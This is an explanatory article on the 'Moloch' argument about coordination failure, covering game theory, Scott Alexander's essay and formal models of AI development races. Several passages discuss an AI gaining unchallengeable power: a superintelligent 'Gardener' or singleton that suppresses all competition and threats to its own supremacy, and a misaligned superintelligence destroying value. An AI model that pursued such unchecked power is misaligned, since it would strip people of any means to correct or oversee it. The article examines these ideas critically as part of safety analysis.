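# The "Moloch" argument about coordination failure and slowing AI development

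## What a coordination failure is

In writing about AI safety, "Moloch" is a name for competitive pressure that makes everyone sacrifice something they value and leaves them all worse off. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Some writers use the idea to argue that AI companies need to slow down together, while others use it to argue that no slowdown could last because somebody would always abandon it.

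Both arguments use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The part they need, on coordination failures, is decades older than the essay and isn't about AI. A coordination failure is an outcome that everyone involved would trade for another available one, but that nobody can escape by acting alone. Alexander calls it a multipolar trap when the people caught in it are several competitors with no authority above them.

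### A lake with a thousand fish farms

One of the essay's examples comes from Alexander's older piece *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, which he wrote about five years before reposting it in 2017. A thousand companies each run one fish farm on a lake. In clean water, a farm earns $1,000 a month. But each farm's waste costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month, so with a thousand farms polluting, each loses $1,000 and earns nothing. Then someone invents a filter that removes a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. Every owner installs one, and every farm earns $700 a month.

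One owner, whom Alexander calls Steve, gets tired of paying and unplugs his filter. He saves $300, loses $1 to his own waste and earns $999, while everyone else drops to $699. The others notice and start to follow him. Once 400 farms have unplugged, they earn $600 each, which is less than they earned when everyone filtered. The owners still running filters earn $300.

| Farms without a filter | Each of them earns | Each farm with a filter earns | The whole lake earns |
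|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 | $700,000 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 | $699,300 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – | $0 |

If *k* farms run without filters, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and each of the others earns 700 − *k*. An owner who unplugs his filter goes from 700 − *k* to 1,000 − (*k* + 1), a gain of $299 no matter how many others have already unplugged. The other 999 farms lose $1 each, so the farms' combined income falls by $700. Once all 1,000 owners have unplugged, the entire $700,000 is gone, even though each owner raised his own income by unplugging.

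The slide stops at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only his own. The term doesn't imply that the outcome is good. John Nash defined the concept in 1950, and as Holt and Roth (2004) note in *The Nash equilibrium*, his definition covers games with any number of players. The farms are in equilibrium when all thousand have unplugged their filters, because an owner who plugged his back in alone would pay $300 for $1 of cleaner water and end the month $299 worse off. Any owner could gain by unplugging his filter if all thousand were running, so that situation is not an equilibrium.

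The slide results from an externality, a cost or benefit that an act brings to people who had no say in it. One farm's waste does $1,000 of damage each month, and $999 of that falls on other farms.

Steve, now poorer than when he started, goes round the lake asking everyone to sign a pact to use filters. Everyone signs except a man called Mike, who goes on earning $999 in water that 999 other people pay to keep clean. Mike is free riding, or enjoying a good that others pay for without paying a share of it. If *m* farms sign and the rest run no filters, each signer earns *m* − 300 dollars, so a pact with holdouts still leaves even its members better off than no pact, provided it has more than 300 of them. Members tend to leave anyway, because each could earn $299 more by doing so.

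Alexander's remedy is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone without a filter. Any fine above $299 a month would be enough. Alexander chose fish farming because the usual libertarian answer, dividing the resource into private plots, fails when waste drifts from one plot to the next. His real example is the collapse of the northern cod fishery off Canada. He argues that the fishermen could see the collapse coming, but none of them wanted to catch less while competitors caught more.

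A race to the bottom is competition in which each side lowers a standard, here the cleanliness of the water, to keep up with the rest. The lake is a fairly gentle case, because an owner who keeps his filter running stays in profit until 700 others have turned theirs off. GreaterWrong's *Moloch*, a wiki entry from the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes a harsher version from Alexander. In it, competitors who refuse to lower the standard die out, and the survivors end up about level with each other and all worse off than before. The entry's own, milder example is scientists who spend more and more hours on grant applications to keep pace with their peers but end up with no more grant money.

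### The prisoner's dilemma

The same trap arises with only two players, A and B. Each can hold back (run the filter) or press on (unplug it). Each cell of the table lists A's payoff and then B's, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A presses on** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by pressing on. If B presses on, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by pressing on. A gets one point more by pressing on in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B can reason in the same way. Both press on and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Both pressing on is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

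The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised 2025) defines the game solely by the order of its payoffs: pressing on alone is best, then holding back together, then pressing on together, then holding back alone. The name comes from a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker about two prisoners in separate cells, each offered leniency for confessing. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had studied the game first. In early 1950 they got two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. Nash pointed out in written comments that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single round, and this difference matters a good deal for possible cures.

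The lake is a many-player prisoner's dilemma of the severe kind because it meets three conditions that the encyclopedia takes from the game theorist Molander. Each owner earns more with every extra filter that someone else runs. Each owner also always earns more by not running their own. And the owners' total earnings rise with each extra filter, up to the last. Some well-known cases fail the third condition, including the "tragedy of the commons" that the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous. In that case, herdsmen overgraze a shared pasture because each keeps the income from an extra cow but shares the damage. A pasture with no cows would waste the grass, though, so the best amount of restraint is well short of total. Anyone who uses the lake as a model for something else assumes that one more party holding back always adds to the total, and that assumption needs checking case by case.

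### The stag hunt

A small change in the payoffs gives a different problem.

| | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A presses on** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, while any of them could catch a passing hare alone. The philosopher Brian Skyrms gives a more everyday example in *Evolution and the Social Contract* (2009). Two men sit side by side in a rowing boat with one oar each. If only one of them rows, the boat goes in circles.

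Here A's best choice depends on B. If B is certain to hold back, A gets 4 by holding back too and only 3 by pressing on, so A has no reason to cheat. If B is certain to press on, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by pressing on. Both holding back and both pressing on are therefore Nash equilibria, and both players prefer the one where they hold back. But doubt about what the other will do can keep them from reaching it.

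Whether A does better by holding back depends on how likely B is to do the same. Let *p* be the probability that B holds back. Holding back earns A 4*p* on average, and pressing on earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore the better choice when *p* is greater than two-thirds. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects 2 from holding back and 2.5 from pressing on, and so presses on. Two sensible players who both want the better outcome can therefore miss it without either being greedy.

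Coordination is harder in larger groups. Hume remarked that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, but a thousand could hardly manage it. Suppose that players get the payoff of 4 only if everybody holds back, that a single defector leaves those who held back with 0, and that the players decide independently. With one other player, A needs to be at least 67% confident that the other will hold back. With nine others, A needs about 96% confidence in each of them, and with 999 others, about 99.96%. In *The Stag Hunt* (2001), Skyrms cites laboratory experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil as evidence that group size does affect real people this way.

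### Changing the payoffs or supplying assurance

The economist Amartya Sen compared the two problems in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967). He called the many-player prisoner's dilemma the "isolation paradox". He called a closely related problem, in which people will cooperate if they are confident that everyone else will, the "assurance problem". Hammond (2008) writes in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* that anyone who cares about the common good should want to turn an isolation paradox into an assurance problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, confidence in others is not enough to make players cooperate, because a player who is quite sure that the other will hold back still gains a point by pressing on.

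The payoffs have to change, most directly through a penalty. If anyone who presses on in the first table loses 2 points, pressing on alone yields 2, which is less than the 3 for holding back together, and pressing on together yields −1, which is less than the 0 for holding back alone. Holding back is then the better choice whatever the other player does, as it would be with any penalty above 1 point. But somebody must be able to catch offenders and impose the penalty.

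Repeated play can change the payoffs without a ruler. Skyrms, who traces the thought to Hobbes and Hume, supposes that after each round there is a 60% chance of another, and compares two strategies. One is always to press on. The other, the "trigger" strategy, is to hold back until the other player presses on and then to press on for good. His payoffs differ a little from those above, but the calculation carries over:

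- Two trigger players earn 7.5 each over the whole game.
- A player who always presses on earns 5.5 against a trigger player, who gets 1.5.
- Two players who always press on earn 2.5 each.

The best response to a trigger player is now to be a trigger player too (a payoff of 7.5 rather than 5.5), and the best response to someone who always presses on is to do the same (2.5 rather than 1.5), so the game has become a stag hunt. With these payoffs, the change happens once the chance of another round exceeds one-third. Skyrms adds that repetition turns the problem of cooperation into a problem of trust without solving it.

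Cooperation is also easier to sustain when nobody knows which round is the last. If both players know, each can press on in the final round without fear of retaliation. Neither then has any future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*, a chapter in an open textbook, gives this as the theoretical result for any fixed number of rounds, but reports that people cooperate more than the theory predicts when they are unsure of each other's tendencies.

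The LessWrong post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* argues that most apparent prisoner's dilemmas in real life are repeated, and so are not really prisoner's dilemmas. That seems right for neighbours round a lake, but it is much less convincing where one side cannot see what the other did, or where a single betrayal decides the contest and the loser cannot retaliate. The second half of the title refers to a further problem, which is that there may be several good equilibria and different players may prefer different ones. For example, two farmers can agree that the filters should run but disagree about who pays for them.

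In a stag hunt, a player who is sure the other will cooperate has no reason not to do the same, but a promise alone may not provide that assurance. In the second table, even if A intends to press on, A gets 3 when B holds back and only 2 when B presses on. So A would like B to believe A's promise to hold back whether or not A means to keep it, and B can work this out. B therefore learns more from seeing A's filter running than from A's promise. This is why verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it, matters even among people who would all rather cooperate.

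Getting a whole group out of the bad equilibrium is harder still. In most of the models that Skyrms surveys, this rarely or never happens, because the first few to hold back do worse than everyone else and soon give up. He describes two exceptions. In one, the group has a central figure who deals with everybody and seldom changes his behavior. If he switches to hunting stag, everyone will probably be hunting stag within two rounds, though a switch to hare spreads just as quickly. In the other, people learn whom to deal with, so the stag hunters find each other and do well, and the rest come to imitate them. A visible first mover can therefore get a whole group to hunt stag, whereas in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma he would only receive the payoff of 0.

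An onlooker who sees everyone pressing on cannot tell whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone pressing on is an equilibrium in both. The games differ in what each player would do if he were certain that the others would hold back. In a stag hunt he would hold back too, but in a prisoner's dilemma he would press on, and he would have good reason to claim beforehand that he would hold back.

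## 1956 to 2014: from Ginsberg's poem to Scott Alexander's essay

Leviticus forbids sacrificing children to Moloch, and Bookforum's *Our Moloch* notes that the Old Testament condemns few crimes more harshly. Scholars still disagree about whether the word named a god, but later writers treated Moloch as one. The Romans cited child sacrifice to him to justify destroying Carthage, and Milton made him the first pagan god to join Satan's war on humankind.

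Allen Ginsberg published "Howl" in 1956. The first part mourns the best minds of his generation, destroyed by madness, and the second names Moloch as the cause. Ginsberg repeats the name in almost every line as he lists prisons, armies, banks, factories, skyscrapers and bombs. The speaker says that Moloch entered his own soul early, too. The people Moloch destroys also help to build it, breaking their backs to lift it to heaven.

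Alexander posted *Meditations on Moloch* on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 30 July 2014. In one version of its opening, he says that he had been reading three things that month: Ginsberg's poem, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence*, and "On Gnon" by another philosopher, Nick Land. He had come to think all three were about the same thing.

### A system that everybody hates

Many commentators take Ginsberg's Moloch to mean capitalism. Alexander agrees that capitalism is a big part of it, but thinks some lines don't fit, such as the one that says Moloch's fate is a cloud of hydrogen. His own reading starts from a joke in the *Principia Discordia*, a mock scripture, in which a man complains to a goddess that people everywhere hurt and rob each other. She asks what is wrong with that, if it's what they want to do. He protests that nobody wants it and everybody hates it.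 She replies that they should stop, then.

Alexander takes "Moloch" to be Ginsberg's name for whatever keeps the system going when everybody hates it. He doesn't believe in the demon, but he likes the personification because trying to picture the system as a person with a plan makes it obvious that no such person exists.

To show how this can happen, he develops a passing remark of Bostrom's about a dystopia without a dictator, which every citizen hates, including the leaders. The country has two rules:

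- Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day.
- If anyone breaks a rule, speaks out against one or fails to enforce one, everyone else must unite to kill that person.

The second rule applies to itself. A citizen who refuses to help kill an offender becomes an offender, so citizens enforce the rules out of fear of one another. The arrangement can last without any supporters as long as everyone expects it to continue.

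This is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, because a citizen who was certain that everyone else would stop tomorrow would stop too. An announcement that everybody believed could end the shocks. It wouldn't clean up the lake full of fish farms, which Alexander includes a few paragraphs later, because each owner there gains by unplugging his filter even if all the others keep theirs running. The essay presents both as multipolar traps without distinguishing them, although they need different solutions.

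### Arms races and an island of rats

Ten examples follow. In the one on arms races, Alexander says large countries spend between 5% and 30% of their budgets on their militaries. In peacetime, that money would be better spent on roads, schools or hospitals. But a country that spends too little risks invasion by a neighbour that spends more. Every country would be better off if none had an army, but no country can bring that about by disbanding its own.

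Alexander mentions only fear as a motive for arming. If countries arm only out of fear, they could disarm together once each could check that the others had done so. If some country would attack a disarmed neighbour, they would also need a way to punish it. He doesn't say which is the case.

Another example is an island with plenty of food and a few newly arrived rats, who live long lives and have time to make art. They breed until the island can't feed any more rats, and after that some of each generation starve. One sect of rats gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. After enough generations no rat makes art any more, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out.

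A small advantage is enough for this. If the artless rats start as 1% of the population and leave 5% more surviving young per generation than the artists do, they make up half the population after about 94 generations and 99% after about 188.

In another version, Alexander has rat scientists warn that the island's nuts will soon run out. A few sects ration their nuts, but the others outcompete them. Then the nuts run out and most of the rats die.

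A farmer on the lake unplugs his filter because he sees that doing so saves him money, so a fine or a good argument might stop him. The rats are trapped by natural selection instead. Those who make art leave fewer descendants, and this happens without any rat noticing it or changing its mind. Persuasion can't solve the problem, because any rats persuaded to make art would also leave fewer descendants. Both mechanisms run through the essay, and the second becomes more important in the discussion of artificial minds.

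The other examples range from sweatshops to cancer, in which a cell that stops cooperating with the rest of the body outbreeds its neighbours. In four more cases, which are milder, an outside force, usually social stigma, prevents a race to the bottom, but nobody can improve matters either. For example, a scientist who adopts stricter statistical methods alone will publish fewer striking results than her colleagues, though each of them would switch if everyone else did.

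### What the examples have in common

People are competing for something, and one of them finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else they value. The others have to do the same or fail, and nobody ends up ahead. Then someone finds the next thing to give up. Alexander expects this to continue until competitors have nothing left to give up.

Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, a blogger's annotated excerpts from the essay, adds a small example. A public school system moved the start of its year from late August to early August, which gave pupils more time to prepare for the year-end tests. The blogger expects other schools to follow. Once they all do, none will have an advantage, and pupils will have lost their August holidays.

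Nobody in these stories has to be greedy. The sweatshop owner might like to pay his workers more, and so might his rivals, but the first to do it would have to raise his prices and would lose his customers. Alexander thinks that Marx understood this well and that people who summarize him as calling capitalists greedy are being unfair to him.

People also have ideas for something better. Alexander offers several modest utopias, including one in which every army is half its current size and one in which all hospitals use medical record systems that can exchange data. Hardly anyone would object to either. He compares institutions to rivers, whose course depends on the shape of the land, whether or not anyone likes where they run. People can dig canals, but only when they have an incentive to.

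### Four restraints and what technology does to them

If every competition worked like the one on the island, people would have lost art, leisure and kindness long ago. Alexander gives four reasons why they haven't, then argues that technology weakens each one.

The first restraint on competition is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor, the animals that find it have more food than they can eat, and for a while they needn't compete. Alexander thinks people now live in a similar period, which the economist Robin Hanson calls the "dream time". People have enough that someone can spend years on philosophy without starving. But the surplus lasts only while the population grows more slowly than the supply of food and other goods. A digital mind could copy itself as fast as it could find computers to run on, and enough copies would use up any surplus.

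Physical limits are the second restraint on competition. A slave owner who stops feeding his slaves gets less work out of them, so past some point cruelty reduces his profit. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who found that ancient slave owners often paid their slaves wages or let them buy their freedom, because it is hard to get good work from someone in a skilled job by whipping them. Drugs that replace sleep would let an owner demand longer hours, and a robot that needs neither food nor sleep would remove these physical limits.

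The third restraint is that many competitions reward people for giving others what they want. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia may be fighting for survival, but it can't let the quality of its coffee fall too far or its customers will leave, and if it cuts wages too far its workers will leave. Alexander lists the ways in which this protection could fail:

- The plantation starts using a pesticide that makes customers sick, and the customers don't know about it.
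- A baby boom leaves five people competing for every job, so the plantation can cut wages.
- Someone invents a machine that picks coffee better and more cheaply than people do.
- The land is home to a rare bird that neither the workers nor the customers care about.

Alexander considers automation the most serious of these threats in the long run. As machines outperform more people, those people lose their value as workers, and without wages they lose their value as customers too. A market can then keep growing while serving almost no one. He sees the same weakness in democracy, where politicians have to please voters but better propaganda would let them win votes without governing well.

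The last restraint, and the only one Alexander calls good, is coordination. Governments coordinate people by combining agreements with enforcement, as do guilds, religions, groups of friends, and students who shun classmates for cheating. But the members of all these groups compete for jobs and status, so the groups can fall into traps of their own.

Alexander says technology should help people coordinate, because the internet makes it easier for them to find each other and organize. But he says coordination works only if those who coordinate have most of the force on their side and nobody has invented a way to make coordination impossible. His example of such an invention is untraceable online markets, which he thinks people will regret after a disaster or two with biological weapons. He also says that a superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than any human, would hold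 most of the power almost by definition, so agreements among humans could not restrain it.

This last step assumes that the superintelligence already exists, and doesn't show that people could not coordinate beforehand, for instance on whether to build one. Alexander predicts that human coordination will fall short in general, but he offers little support for this beyond the untraceable markets. This prediction is the least supported part of his argument about technology, and any question about slowing AI depends on it. Critics have also objected to the pessimism of the whole argument. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander’s Moloch*, for example, attributes it to an apparent assumption that people are entirely selfish.

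### Two ways for it to end

Alexander expects the process to end in one of two ways unless people make an extraordinary effort to divert it. He associates the first with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI. People build a superintelligence but fail to give it the right goal, and it turns everything it can reach into something worthless, such as paper clips. Alexander calls this "the ultimate trap", but it fits his own definition poorly, because a single machine with no rivals isn't caught in a multipolar trap, and he blames the outcome on its makers not being clever enough. He does not argue that competition between AI developers would lead them to neglect safety, although people now often use "Moloch" to mean exactly that.

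The second ending comes from Hanson, who has written about a future economy of "ems", or emulated minds, each a copy of a particular person's brain running on a computer. Since copying an em would cost very little, ems would multiply until they earned just enough to cover their running costs. *Superintelligence* also covers this. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of one of its chapters, it would often be convenient to make a copy for a job and turn it off afterwards.

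Hanson thinks such a world might not be so bad. Alexander had already disagreed with him on 13 July 2014, in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (reprinted in Slate Star Codex Abridged). He argued that ems would be able to edit their own minds and each other's. Love, family, art and hobbies take up time and earn little, so ems who removed them would outcompete ems who kept them. A few might hold out on principle for a while, but they would go extinct, like the rats who made art.

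Bostrom worried that competition might remove consciousness as well, if being conscious doesn't help anyone produce more. That would leave a rich and complicated economy with nobody to enjoy it, which he called "a Disneyland with no children". Alexander took up the idea in his essay, treating consciousness as the last thing competitors could give up.

How bad the em economy would be depends on whether the things people care about are useless to a competitor. This is an open question, at least for happiness. *Superintelligence 18* lists whether happy ems would work harder as one consideration. If they would, competition would favor happiness. Alexander's conclusion needs the stronger claim that, with enough editing, somebody could always find a version of the mind that works just as well without happiness.

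Sotala (2012) raised this worry before Alexander's essay, in *Technology will destroy human nature*. He thought it might prove impossible to regulate AI development well enough to prevent superintelligent machines. In that case, he argued, it might also be impossible to ensure that the safe ones prevail, because machines that don't have to respect human life and property could beat machines that do. He compared the machines without those constraints to "Spiegelman's monsters", strands of genetic material that biologists copied repeatedly in a test tube until the strands had lost nearly everything they didn't need for copying.

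### Gnon and the walled garden

The English philosopher Nick Land is known as "the father of accelerationism", according to the encyclopedia article *Nick Land*. Accelerationism is roughly the view that people should speed up capitalism and technology instead of restraining them. "Gnon" is Land's shorthand for "Nature and Nature's God", with the initials reversed and the A changed to an O. By Alexander's account, Land thinks societies decline when they defy natural law too much, for example by supporting people who could not survive on their own, so he wants people to conform to it.

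Alexander agrees that the pressure is real, but sees no reason to give in to it. A society that gives in might last slightly longer than its neighbours, but the next round of competition could still destroy it. He sees no more moral authority in the process that selects societies than in evolution, which produced wasps whose young eat living caterpillars from the inside. Even if patriarchy helped a society outcompete its neighbours, that would not make it good for women.

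He also says that Land overlooks the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines this as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is true, something could win a long competition and become brilliant as a result without wanting anything worthwhile. Someone who welcomes the winner in advance is assuming that its intelligence will bring worthwhile goals.

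Land belonged to neoreaction, an online movement whose members reject democracy and want strong, hierarchical rule. Another neoreactionary, Warg Franklin, hoped to tame Gnon, which he divided into capitalism, war, evolution and the spread of ideas. In the passage Moontower Meta excerpts, Franklin describes civilization as the work of turning savages into gardeners. He concedes that people might manage this only inside "a small walled garden", a society with a powerful central ruler and binding traditions.

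Alexander thinks Franklin's proposal is the strongest argument for authoritarian rule that he knows. Earlier in the essay, he calls a monarch the one ruler who stands outside every competition, because he has already won them all. (A real monarch has to keep his generals and officials loyal, so this is only partly true.) Alexander describes politics as a trade-off between tyranny and coordination failure. A country with nobody in charge is stuck in all of its traps, and putting one person in charge can free it but might give it a Stalin.

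He objects that the wall won't hold. Even if the ruler governs well, keeps business under control, and bans research on biological weapons and advanced AI, other countries may do none of this. They would still compete with the walled state through their armies, exports and ideas, and their disasters could spread across its borders. The ruler could lose, join the race to the bottom, or spend more and more of the country's resources on defending the wall. In each case, outsiders would increasingly determine what kind of state he could run.

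This is the closest Alexander comes to discussing a slowdown in AI. The walled state's unilateral slowdown fails because the rest of the world carries on. He doesn't consider what would happen if the other countries adopted the same ban. In one place, though, he says that people who create new minds rapidly will outcompete everyone else unless everyone can coordinate to ban the practice. So he allows for an agreement in principle, even if he expects little from one.

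### The Gardener

If a garden fails because of what lies outside its walls, it is safe only when nothing lies outside them. Alexander concludes that people need to put a "Gardener" in charge of the whole universe, by which he means a superintelligence that aims to satisfy human values.

Bostrom had a word for an authority of this kind. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it effectively controls the major features of its territory, including taxes and borders. A world government doesn't qualify if independent space colonies are within reach of Earth. On the other hand, a singleton doesn't have to be a government in the usual sense. Bostrom's examples include:

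- a democratic world republic
- a world dictatorship
- a superintelligent machine that nobody can threaten or obstruct
- a world in which all advanced cultures have come to share the same basic values
- a moral code that tells its followers to favor others who follow it, and that spreads until breaking it no longer pays anyone.

A singleton could solve coordination problems on a global scale, from arms races to evolutionary pressures that lead to terrible outcomes. The main danger is a bad singleton. People can leave a badly governed country, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to a better example abroad, but none of this is possible under a bad singleton. Bostrom added that with good enough surveillance or mind control, a singleton might last forever. He thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form.

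Alexander's Gardener is a superintelligence, and he takes his account of how it could arise from *Superintelligence*. Once people can build machines more intelligent than themselves, those machines can build still more intelligent ones, and so on, faster and faster. The first to start this process might get so far ahead that it could permanently suppress all competition. If it held human values, it could then protect those values from the pressures that had been eroding them.

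This plan works only if one project gets far ahead of the rest and has given its machine the right values. If several such machines improved at about the same pace, none could suppress the others, and they would compete with far greater powers than people have. Alexander says that humanity would then be "super-doomed". The essay has no plan for a close contest. Later writers have objected to the Gardener itself, arguing that the idea excuses seizing total power.

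Alexander prefers a single ruler to continued competition partly because a ruler can decide to spare something. Bostrom had suggested that even someone who regards superintelligence as the higher good could leave humanity a small reserve, perhaps one galaxy, and lose almost nothing. Alexander argues that competitors can't make even that concession. In his example, rats filling an island never set aside a corner for the ones who like to make art, because any rats that moved into it would benefit.

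He ends the essay by setting Elua, a god of flowers and free love from the *Kushiel* fantasy novels, against Moloch, and writes that "only another god can kill Moloch". He then returns to the opening of "Howl", where Ginsberg saw the best minds of his generation destroyed. Alexander says that he has seen the best minds of his own generation identify a problem and start work on it.

### AI as the final danger and the cure

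AI therefore has two roles in the essay. It is a threat, because it could remove the last restraints on competition or destroy everything through a badly chosen goal. It is also the only thing that Alexander thinks could stop competition for good. The outcome depends on whose values the first superintelligence has, so he wants people to work on its values.

Alexander does not call for slowing AI down, and his argument doesn't settle whether anyone should. A reader who accepts it could want more time, because a mistake in the first superintelligence would be permanent. But the same reader could want a careful developer to hurry, because the first machine to get far enough ahead decides everything, and until then people go on losing things they value to competition. The right choice depends on how hard it is to give a machine human values, and on who would build a superintelligence first if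 the careful developers waited. Alexander doesn't estimate either in the essay.

The word has since become looser. *Beware the Fires of Moloch*, an article about the history of the name in the Jewish magazine Moment, reports that people in technology circles soon used it both for a superintelligence that might end the world and for the market forces behind it. The article quotes Alexander's line about handing civilization over to a "blind idiot alien god" as a warning about superintelligence, but in the essay that line is about an economy of competing minds. The difference matters for policy because stopping Moloch means not building a superintelligence if the word refers to the machine, whereas Alexander's way of stopping the competition is to build one.

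On 6 August 2014, a week after the essay appeared, Stuart Armstrong wrote on LessWrong that the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford center where he and Bostrom worked, might try to do some research on the idea.

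## From 2013: models and experiments on competition in AI

Nine months before Alexander's essay, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The journal *AI & Society* published a version of the paper in 2016, and later models of AI races often build on it.

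### A race between teams

Each team has a capability, *c*, which it can't change, and a safety level, *s*, which it chooses. Safety runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's precautions matter, because no other team builds an AI.

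A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At zero enmity, a team doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Capabilities are random, and every value between 0 and a maximum, µ, is equally likely. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains only one point, which is rarely enough to overtake a more capable rival. If µ is 0.1, a team can overtake any rival by giving up a tenth of full safety.

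For example, two teams, A and B, might have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, with neither knowing how capable it or its rival is. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of success and there is no disaster. If A lowers its safety to 0.8, it wins the race 68% of the time. Its AI works in 80% of those cases, so its chance of success rises to 54.4%. B's chance falls to 32%, and the remaining 13.6% is the chance of disaster.

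B can do the same, and each cut gives the other team a reason to cut again. They stop at a safety level of 0.5, where the extra wins from another cut no longer make up for the extra disasters. Each team then has a 25% chance of success, down from 50%, and the chance of disaster is 50%. As in a prisoner's dilemma, trust alone wouldn't help them.

Teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain from a further small cut no longer exceeds the expected loss. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cut does harm only if the team would have won anyway, which with *n* equal teams happens 1/*n* of the time, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The two are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that comes to more than 1, teams choose complete safety. With two teams,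 an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, *s* is exactly 1, so neither team cuts safety.

More teams raise the risk because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, while the gain from cutting safety stays the same. In the first example, going from two teams to five lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%.

### What the teams know about each other

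Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if each team knows its own capability, and if every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
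| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, because it would seldom win anyway. Stronger teams then cut safety a little too, to stay ahead of weak ones. The most capable team still wins, and it takes large risks only if its own capability is low, which means every other team's is too. This is less likely with more teams, so five teams are safer than two in the last two rows when each knows only its own capability.

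When every team knows everything, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose that enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could overtake it by dropping just below 0.2, and the rival would prefer a nearly 20% chance of success to losing. If the leader chose 0.3, the rival could overtake it only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader therefore settles at 0.3. Since only the gap matters in this case, two evenly matched teams are equally dangerous whether both are brilliant or both are poor.

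In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams knew almost nothing, even about their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies that publish their scores on shared tests know a good deal more, and this knowledge makes an unregulated race more dangerous. Secrecy isn't an obvious remedy, though. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it can interfere with trust and make it harder to reach agreements, which they recommend as a way out of the equilibrium. Verifying those agreements would also require some of the same knowledge.

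The results also depend on who suffers from a disaster and how badly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster hurts all firms equally, giving each a payoff of 0. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on the developer who skips the precautions. Because the 2013 paper has no payoff below 0, a disaster is no worse than losing for a team with an enmity of 1. Someone who thinks a disaster could kill everyone would rate it far worse than losing, and that can change which game the teams are playing.

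### When a race becomes a stag hunt

Two studies in 2026 used a game that shows how this can happen even when the risk falls only on the company that takes it. In each round, two companies each choose either safe development, which moves them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moves them one and a half. Neither knows beforehand how many rounds the race will last. The company in front at the end gets 100 points, or the two split the prize if they are level. They also earn points in every round: 1 each if both are safe, 2 each if both are unsafe, and, if only one is unsafe, 2.4 for that company and 0.6 for the other. Unsafe choices raise a company's own risk of a setback in which it loses everything.

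*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points out that a single round isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because two unsafe companies earn more than two safe ones. Over a whole race, two companies that are always safe expect 59 points each. Two that are always unsafe expect 68 points each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback, so both would do better by being safe once the risk of a setback exceeds about 13%.

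The same payoffs give three further ranges if each company has to pick one policy for the whole race. The race is a prisoner's dilemma from 13% to about 51%, and a stag hunt from there to 92%. Above 92%, being safe is better whatever the other company does. The experiment's main finding, as given in its title, is that falling behind drives players to unsafe choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play the game and found, according to its title, that the models followed extreme policies while people varied more.

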